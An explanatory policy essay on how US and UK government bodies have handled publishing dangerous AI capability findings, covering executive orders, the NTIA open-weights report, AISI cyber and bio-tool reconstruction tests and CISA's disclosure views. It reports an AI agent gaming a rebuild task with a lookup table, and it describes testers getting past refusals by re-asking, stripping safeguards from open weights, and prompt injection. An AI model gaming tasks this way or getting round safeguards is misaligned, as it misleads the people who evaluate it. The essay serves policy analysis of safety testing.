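# How US and UK government bodies have weighed publishing dangerous AI capability findings

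## The choice to publish or withhold, and Executive Order 14110's rule of reporting to government

AI developers and government institutes test advanced AI models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, mainly by attacking computer systems or making biological weapons. A dangerous capability finding is a result showing that a model can, or nearly can, give such help. Someone must decide who learns of the finding and in how much detail. Publishing it lets health agencies, software firms and other scientists prepare for the threat, but attackers can read it too. Since 2023, government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom have used approaches ranging from confidential reports to selective publication.

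Four things can become public, each with different risks. A developer can release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, and in practice nobody can recall it. A tester can disclose only that a capability exists, or also publish scores showing how often the model succeeds and how far it is ahead of others. Publishing the test tasks and methods lets other scientists repeat the work, but in biology a good test question may reveal part of a dangerous procedure, and a public test loses its value once later models train on the answers.

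Governments could borrow from two older practices in computer security. Some researchers favour full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw at once, even if no fix exists. They argue that publicity forces slow companies to act. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and publish after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Under both practices, researchers usually publish the details because the maker can patch the flaw.

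Biologists have more reason to withhold findings, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. They worry about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In 2011 two teams, under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the methods. Opponents replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Officials never found a workable way to give the methods only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case, and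 both papers appeared in full that year.

### What section 4.2(a) required

The first American rule for AI findings created a restricted channel that ran only from companies to the government. President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, so the duty could begin before a model existed.

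The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, can be used in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber-attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still meets the definition, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

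Nobody can apply that definition to a model that is still in training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The order therefore used a stand-in that a company can count in advance, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion);
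- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23, a thousandth of the general figure.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if their clusters could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

Companies above the line owed the government three kinds of information. They had to describe their training plans and the security around them. They had to report who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them. And they had to hand over the results of AI red teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or do harm, along with whatever they had done to reduce the risks it found. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidance for such tests. Before that guidance existed,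 companies had to include the results of any red teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication or propagation.

Section 4.2(a) covers only tests that a company "has conducted" and does not require it to run any of them, so a company that never tested for a biological capability had no biological result to report. The section also does not restrict model weights. The order dealt with open-weight models only by requesting a separate study, which the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, delivered in 2024.

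In a hypothetical case under the order, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its red team asks twenty volunteers without laboratory training to plan how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Experts judge three of the plans workable when the volunteers use only a search engine and twelve when they use the model. The company retrains the model to refuse such requests, and the number of workable plans made with it falls to four. The Commerce Department would already have known about the training run and the protections around the weights. It would then have received the biological test result and an account of the retraining. It might not have received the volunteers' exact tasks, because the order called for results and mitigations but did not mention test materials.

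The order would give nobody outside the government a right to this information. A hospital, a rival developer or a university virologist would learn that the capability existed only if the company chose to publish it, which the order neither required nor forbade. The company could also release the model, including its weights, the day after reporting the finding, because section 4.2(a) gave Commerce no power to stop a release. If the company had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 operations, below the reporting threshold, it would not have had to report the finding at all.

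### The proposed Commerce rule and the Defense Production Act

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Each quarter, a company would report any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that fell below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau would use a separate survey for models trained on biological sequences.

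The questions were to cover the order's three subjects, plus other information on safety and reliability or on risks to national security. The notice lists this fourth subject among those that section 4.2(a)(i) mandates, although the order contains only three. The addition would have helped cover tests that fit no listed category, but it would also have let officials ask about almost anything.

The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

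In the Federal Register, the bureau described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Everything a company submitted would have fallen under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from publishing or disclosing it unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. The notice has no provision for a public summary, even one that leaves out the companies' names. Secrecy would have protected trade secrets, which makes companies more willing to be frank, and limited the spread of dangerous information. But the rule did not separate these two purposes, so a harmless fact of great public interest would have received the same protection as a dangerous protocol.

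Critics also objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could secure supplies for the military. They argued that an Act for directing factory production gave no authority for continuing oversight of commercial software that the government was not buying, and that Congress had never voted for such oversight. They could point to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, in which the bureau used the language of a safety regulator and spoke of making sure that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

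Commerce's defence rested on the breadth of the text. The Act lets the President obtain information by regulation as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, a term that covers homeland security. The department then gave four reasons for needing to know about these models:

- Arms makers, signals-intelligence firms and cybersecurity companies would want to build the models into their products, so officials had to know whether enough American models would be available.
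- Unreliable models could cause fatal accidents in military use.
- Enemies might disable or manipulate a model on which the armed forces relied.
- Adversaries might use the models to make weapons, and the government had to judge whether to invest in countermeasures.

Any large buyer would recognise the first three reasons. The case for collecting a biological-weapons result rests mostly on the fourth, which is further from production and supply but still within a plausible reading of "national defence". A power to study industry easily covers a single survey, but it is harder to justify an open-ended quarterly reporting duty under that power. The critics had a stronger argument against that duty than against the government's right to ask at all. No court settled the matter. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had made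 the rule final.

### The 10^26 threshold in 2026

Even without the revocation, the threshold would have missed some models that advanced the frontier. Some of the clearest evidence so far comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026 in response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on AI development. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of those had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

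In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. backslashN also cited a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Commerce's proposed definition of training included those stages too, so the comparison with the American rule is fair. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

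The compute threshold would probably still have caught some of the most powerful models. It would have missed many others that were far more capable than anything available in 2023, because developers had learned to get more from each operation. The gap might have been small for a company like Anthropic, because one training run above the threshold would have brought questions about "any developed dual-use foundation model", a term that Commerce defined without a compute figure. The bureau would have missed more from efficient developers that never crossed the threshold, since it would never have sent them questions. Commerce could have lowered the threshold, but it would have had to keep doing so, and each cut would have drawn in more companies whose models posed no special danger. Outsiders had been guessing the compute figures wrongly, so officials would have depended on the companies'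 own counts to know who owed a report.

### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmarks

The Trump administration returned to the problem after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to measure what models can do rather than count training operations. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence service, would use it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".

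This avoids the weakness of the compute threshold, since an efficient model with dangerous skills can also fail the test. However, a company could work out for itself whether it had to report under Biden's order, whereas now it must ask the government. Officials are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the new order gives no criteria for what is appropriate. The audience is formally wider than under the Defense Production Act because it includes researchers, but it does not include the public.

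Participation is voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public launch may come later than this limited release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and supports the cut on the grounds that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

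The order is also narrower, with benchmarks for cyber capability but none for biology, so it would not cover the invented pathogen result above. It is more open about software flaws. Government and industry are to validate vulnerabilities and distribute patches through a clearinghouse, an approach close to coordinated disclosure. The flaws a model finds are therefore meant to reach the people who can fix them, while the government's measurement of how well the model finds them stays classified.

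Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step towards more systematic management of security risks. Secrecy about the tasks is reasonable because a developer that had seen them could train a model to pass or fail. That reason does not apply to the rules of the process. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep the red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers could tell whether they were under review.

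The administration has also kept the rules secret. It finished the voluntary framework around 1 August 2026, but in September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not released the text. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

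The releases then stopped. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document of 31 July entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberation. The Information, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, reported in November that officials had refused to release the information despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. Under Trump's order the public can read neither the findings nor the framework for handling them, whereas under Biden's it could read the reporting rule, though not the reports.

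Critics also dispute whether the framework is voluntary. Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that several government actions together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Conner first set out the argument in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and by October was describing a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI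 the "green light" for a broad launch.

Section 3 of the order appears to rule this out, with a clause stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. But the clause limits only what officials may do under section 3, and Commerce's export-control powers come from elsewhere. Conner's claim that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is an inference about motive. The rest of the argument does not depend on that claim, because within one month the government had taken two models off the market and delayed the full release of a third. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the lack of published rules and court review.

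If Conner is right, the 2026 arrangement links reporting a finding to releasing a model. Under section 4.2(a) of Biden's order, reporting a finding had no bearing on whether a company could release its model. A company now has reason to fear that bringing a finding to the government will delay its launch, which gives it a motive to test less or share less. In Lawfare, Conner also asks whether the framework stops American developers from sharing their models with foreign governments, including Britain's testers, which nobody outside the process can yet answer.

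## The NTIA's 2024 report on releasing model weights

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy to the President. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the work. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. That July, it published its recommendations in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

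The NTIA wrote mostly about releasing models and only briefly about releasing test results. An attacker can use released weights to get help with a weapon, while a published finding only shows that the model can give that help. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards. Once the weights are released, anyone can strip the safeguards with a little further training, run the model on a private machine and pass on copies. The French company Mistral AI, for instance, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

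### Three comparisons for marginal risk

The NTIA asked about marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what exists anyway. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from each of these:

- similar models whose weights stay closed;
- other technologies, such as search engines, and AI models too small to meet the order's definition;
- open-weight models that anyone can already download.

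The hypothetical biological test described earlier illustrates these comparisons. Twenty volunteers produced three workable plans with a search engine, twelve with the new model, and four once the company had trained the model to refuse. Suppose they produce seven with the best existing open-weight model. If the company releases the weights and users remove the refusals, the volunteers can again produce twelve. The release then adds eight plans compared with keeping the model closed, nine compared with a search engine, and five compared with the existing open-weight model. If the existing model had already yielded eleven plans, the release would add only one to that total, and blocking it would achieve little.

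This also exposes a weakness, because ten developers in a row could each release a slightly more dangerous model and truthfully say that it had added almost no danger. The NTIA saw part of the problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but it proposed no limit on the total risk.

The NTIA wrote in July 2024 that no current model, open or closed, offered help with biological weapons beyond what people could find on the internet. It added that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so information might not be the main obstacle. The agency worried more about future models, especially any trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons data, and about biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that can produce new biological information. Many of these tools are far smaller than the models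 the order defined.

The statement about uplift described the models of 2024 and is now out of date. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which language models had not made novices more successful. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models were giving more accurate advice by 2026. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back, although better advice does not prove that a novice would now succeed. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that AI is making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

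The NTIA's evidence on cyber-attacks was more mixed. Attackers could use open-weight models to write convincing fake emails, clone voices, produce malware or search for software flaws, and Meta's Llama 2 may already have helped some of them steal login details. But anyone could use free hacking tools such as Metasploit, and experienced hackers might see no reason to switch. The agency expected phishing to be affected most in the near term and called the overall marginal risk unclear. It also noted that defenders benefit because they can adapt an open-weight model to detect attacks without sending sensitive data to another company.

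### Restrict, monitor or promote

One of the three policies the NTIA considered was restricting the release of weights through bans, export controls, licences or a compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous models from terrorists and hostile states, but it would also hamper outside audits and safety research and push investment abroad. It would fail if other countries kept releasing similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code.

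The government could instead promote openness with subsidies and procurement rules. Academics and small firms would gain most, but officials would be less able to understand or respond to a new danger.

The NTIA recommended that the government leave developers free to release weights, but monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. Monitoring would cost public money and burden companies, and badly handled disclosures could expose trade secrets. The agency accepted those drawbacks because the evidence supported neither restrictions nor a promise never to impose them. It also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge it, since outsiders learn most from models whose inner workings they can examine.

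The plan had three steps. First, officials would collect evidence through audits and research, and keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses. Next, they would evaluate the evidence against those thresholds. Finally, they would restrict access to models or take other measures, such as controlling laboratory materials.

An appendix illustrates the process with a grid showing how much education a person using AI would need to make a weapon and how hard the materials would be to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make one with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it still took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, they would do nothing. The NTIA offered the grid only as an example and left specialists to set the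 real thresholds, so its plan doesn't specify any point at which the government must act.

In its one direct recommendation about publishing dangerous capability findings, the NTIA said that the government should decide which dual-use foundation models need testing before their weights become widely available, and that the results should be public "to the extent possible". The NTIA did not explain what would make publication impossible, so the phrase could cover a pathogen protocol, a trade secret or results that are merely embarrassing. It still favoured publication, whereas two months later another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed the reporting rule under which all results would have stayed confidential. The difference is partly justified, because the NTIA was writing about models that developers planned to release. Anyone can repeat a test on a public model,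 so keeping the results secret gives little protection.

### The policymaking runway

The NTIA conceded that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model "might arise only after" its release, when nobody can recall the weights.

The NTIA's report treats closed models as leading indicators for open-weight ones. Open-weight models tend to match the best closed models within months or years, so a dangerous capability in a closed model is a warning that open-weight models may later have it. The NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway." The report therefore recommends audits of closed models, even though its subject is open weights.

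Commenters disagreed in 2024 about how long the gap was. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to about eight. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap in cyber capability as the time between the release of a closed model and that of the open-weight model that matched it. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with over ten years' experience. It also ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32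 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer models were also cheaper to run than the closed ones they matched. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

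In April 2026 Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole simulated attack. At the 2025 pace, defenders could have expected an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027. With a gap of 4 to 7 months, they could have expected one between August and November 2026, a period that has already passed. The UK institute cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat April's unusually large jump.

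The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated cyberattack in one of ten attempts.

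Kimi K3's other results were much weaker than those of the leading American models. On average it reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, the best of which completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The benchmark gives credit for each stage from triggering a flaw to taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which attackers can run any code, but the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

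The time defenders have to prepare therefore depends on which attacks they fear. It was about three months for a first success against a small, weakly protected network, which matters because an attacker who can try ten times needs to succeed only once. Kimi K3 had not caught up on reliable attacks or on serious new exploits against a browser. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that had been planted deliberately. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

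Even seven months is a short time to make policy. Commerce spent almost fifteen months on its reporting rule for Executive Order 14110 and never finished it. Officials can act faster through export controls, which the NTIA had named as one possible basis for restricting weights. Commerce used them against Anthropic in June 2026, but it has no comparable power over a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. The Kimi K3 assessment came four days before the planned release and was close to the public pre-release test that the NTIA had wanted, but it could only serve as a warning.

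### American tests of Chinese models

The NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to do much of the monitoring. Since the renaming, CAISI's published work has concentrated on China. In 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier across a range of benchmarks. The British figure for the same model was five months on short cyber tasks, so the lag for one skill may be well below the general average.

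American bodies now appear to publish more about Chinese models than about American ones. The model evaluations among CAISI's recent updates cover three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. American models appear in the Kimi K3 assessment mainly for comparison, with averages for the leading group. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes jointly published pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the UK AI Security Institute's blog still lists the tests.

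There is an innocent explanation for why CAISI publishes mainly on models that trail the leading ones. Anyone may test an open-weight model and publish the score, whereas American developers share unreleased models under agreements, and Trump's 2026 order makes the government's cyber benchmarking classified. Commercial rivalry probably plays a part too, since CAISI chose in 2025 to compare models' price and popularity, which have little to do with whether they are dangerous. Whatever the motive, this choice fits badly with the NTIA's plan, because the leading indicators are closed models and the best of those are American. CAISI's results show how far behind the trailing models are but give less notice of what those models will be able to do next. The British institute fills part of the gap by publishing results on named American models, including Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

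### Rebuilding a withheld tool from its paper

Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper describing the method but keep the code and weights private. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes a graded version of this approach, with checks on users that depend on the tool's risk. Such a system offers little protection if outsiders can rebuild the tool from the paper.

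The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested that possibility and announced the results in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives the full study. The researchers gave four AI coding agents the training data for a published tool and either the abstract or the full text of its paper. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to build a working version. The researchers scored each copy as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure.

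The results varied with the tool:

- ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape. Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score with the full paper, and the best attempt by the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 97.7%. The original training code, run for the same 12 hours, reached only 89%.
- All four agents came within about two points of 100% on average for a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which the researchers did not name.
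- No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well only by returning known structures from a lookup table.

An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average. Withholding most of the paper made little difference, since the agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full text.

These numbers are in some ways too high as a measure of the danger. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and an AI judge found signs that the agents remembered details of it in 17 of 24 attempts. The closed-source tool is a better test of withholding code, but its score counts only how many of the proposed molecules are chemically valid. All the agents found this easy, and a valid molecule may not do anything. The researchers also supplied the training data, which a cautious developer could withhold. Muthupandiyan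 and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself control access to what a tool can do, and they suggest more work on controlling data. For a simple tool with public data, publishing the method may come close to releasing the model. Complex tools have so far been harder to copy, though the original RFdiffusion3 code also failed within the 12-hour limit.

### Supporters and critics of the NTIA's conclusion

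Companies that build on open models had pressed for the NTIA's conclusion. The data company Databricks told the agency that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks, even for the most advanced models, and GitHub wrote that the evidence did not justify restrictions. One argument against restriction has grown stronger since, because the leading open-weight models that the two governments tested in 2026 came from China. An American ban would have burdened American researchers and small firms while leaving GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 available to everyone. A ban in 2024 might have slowed the Chinese developers, since foreign laboratories can learn from the design of American open models, as the NTIA acknowledged, but it is hard to say by how much.

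Critics point out that release is permanent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public, and British testing supports this. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Before release, developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by leaving it out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this works on protein models without much damage to their other abilities, but that further training may undo it.

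Given the evidence available in 2024, the NTIA was right not to recommend a ban on releasing model weights. Its assumption that a warning would leave officials time to act was weaker, since the agency admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. When there are a few months to act, the people best placed to use a warning are those who patch software and defend networks. Most of them will hear it only if someone publishes the results for closed models.

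## CISA's case for testing AI as software is tested

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the US body that works most closely with those defenders. It protects civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, but it does not decide who may release an AI model. Its staff scan for weaknesses, try to break into systems with the owners' permission, and help researchers and software makers coordinate the disclosure of flaws.

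In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), Jonathan Spring, then CISA's deputy chief AI officer, and Divjot Singh Bawa, then a strategic adviser there, argued that people who test AI should stop reinventing what software testers already know. Software testers have an established process called TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Verification checks whether a program meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. Spring and Bawa argued that AI red teaming is one part of TEVV for AI, which is itself part of software TEVV because AI systems are software. Software TEVV has more than forty years of practice behind it. They count only third-party tests as red teaming, whereas Executive Order 14110 also covered a company's tests of its own models.

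They answer three reasons people give for treating AI as a special case. One is that AI testers must worry about safety as well as security, but software makers have long had to do the same. In 1986 faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors appear unpredictably, and engineers can struggle to reproduce them or find the lines of code responsible.

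Spring and Bawa use automatic braking in cars as an example of how engineers already test for accuracy and the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. People also say that AI needs special tests for these. Automatic brakes have to work when a pedestrian steps out, the road is slippery or the driver is too close to the car in front. Their designers estimate how likely such events are, choose a safety margin, and then test whether the real system behaves as they assumed.

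The remaining reason is that AI is unpredictable, since the same question can produce different answers and a small change in wording can greatly change the answer. Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software is unpredictable too. They cite Rice's theorem, which proves that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. They also cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing one or a few bytes in a network message could give an attacker total control of the machine.

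Spring and Bawa overstate this last point when they call software "fundamentally probabilistic". Neither of their examples involves chance. Rice's theorem limits what anyone can prove about programs, and the NGINX flaw was a mistake in the code. But both examples support the more modest claim that testers cannot foresee everything a program will do, which is enough to justify using the same general process for AI.

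However, all their examples are malfunctions. A model that helps a novice plan a pathogen is answering the question well, and the same knowledge may make it useful to a vaccine researcher. Testers can include such misuse in TEVV by adding a requirement that the model not help with weapons, then checking whether the model meets it. But TEVV does not specify whom to tell if the model fails. Spring and Bawa do not say whether anyone should publish the findings of AI red teaming.

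### CISA on openness and information sharing

CISA came closer to the question of making dangerous capability findings public in July 2024, when two of its open source software specialists published *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (Cable and Black, 2024). The article defended the release of open-weight models, as CISA had in its evidence to the NTIA. Security specialists had debated for decades whether to publish tools that help both defenders and attackers. Cable and Black reported a "general consensus" that publication does more good than harm, partly because attackers often obtain the tools anyway.

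Anyone who accepts that consensus has an even stronger case for publishing scores on cyber tasks, because a test score helps an attacker much less than a working tool does. Cable and Black do not make this argument. The consensus comes from a field in which defenders can repair the flaws that the tools expose, and biologists have no reason to assume that it applies to them.

Cable and Black distinguish deliberate harms, such as a cyber-attack, from harms that the person running the model doesn't want, such as a security flaw in a model that a power company uses. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open source security, noted that the same distinction applies to ordinary software. Openness helps most with unwanted harms, because the people running the model want to fix them. Cable and Black concede that malicious users will get round many protections against deliberate harm, and they have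 more confidence in making other software harder to attack. Dangerous capability findings mostly concern deliberate harm, so by this reasoning the people who most need a finding about cyber capabilities are the makers of the software under threat.

CISA says its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, issued in January 2025, guides AI providers, developers and adopters on voluntarily sharing AI-related cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners. A company could use this channel to warn others that its model had found a flaw in hospital software. The playbook does not require companies to publish their findings, and it does not cover findings about pathogens.

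CISA has also recognised limits to the comparison with software. In July 2026 it advised federal agencies to evaluate "open source" AI differently from open source software, because developers can release a model under an open licence while keeping its training data private, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Cable and Black had similarly written that users without the training data have little ability to understand or repair a model's weaknesses.

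### Applying software's disclosure customs to AI

Others have inferred that some AI findings should follow the disclosure customs of computer security. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, argue for coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Their example is the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has collected reports of software flaws, arranged fixes across the affected companies and then published advisories. They argue this for jailbreaks because a developer can usually fix one after learning of it, and they do not extend the argument to every finding of a dangerous capability.

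The hypothetical biological test described earlier shows why the extension is difficult. Suppose an outside tester finds that the model raises the number of workable plans from three to twelve. Under coordinated disclosure, the tester tells the developer, who trains the model to refuse, and the number of plans falls to four. The tester publishes after 90 days. This works fairly well if the model runs only on the developer's computers, but it fails if the weights are already public, because users can remove the refusals. Waiting might still give health officials and companies that make DNA to order some time to prepare, but 90 days is far too short to develop a vaccine.

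Even flaws in closed models may have no complete fix. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, notes that machine-learning flaws are often harder to pin down than software flaws, because data shapes a model more than a programmer's logic does, yet they can be easy to exploit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, warns of prompt injection, in which a model treats planted text as instructions. Database programmers stopped a similar attack, SQL injection, by strictly separating data from commands. Language models do not make that separation, so the NCSC thinks developers may never fully stop prompt injection, according to Security On Screen's *Mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches, NCSC warns*. A publication deadline can push a company to release a patch only if someone knows how to write one.

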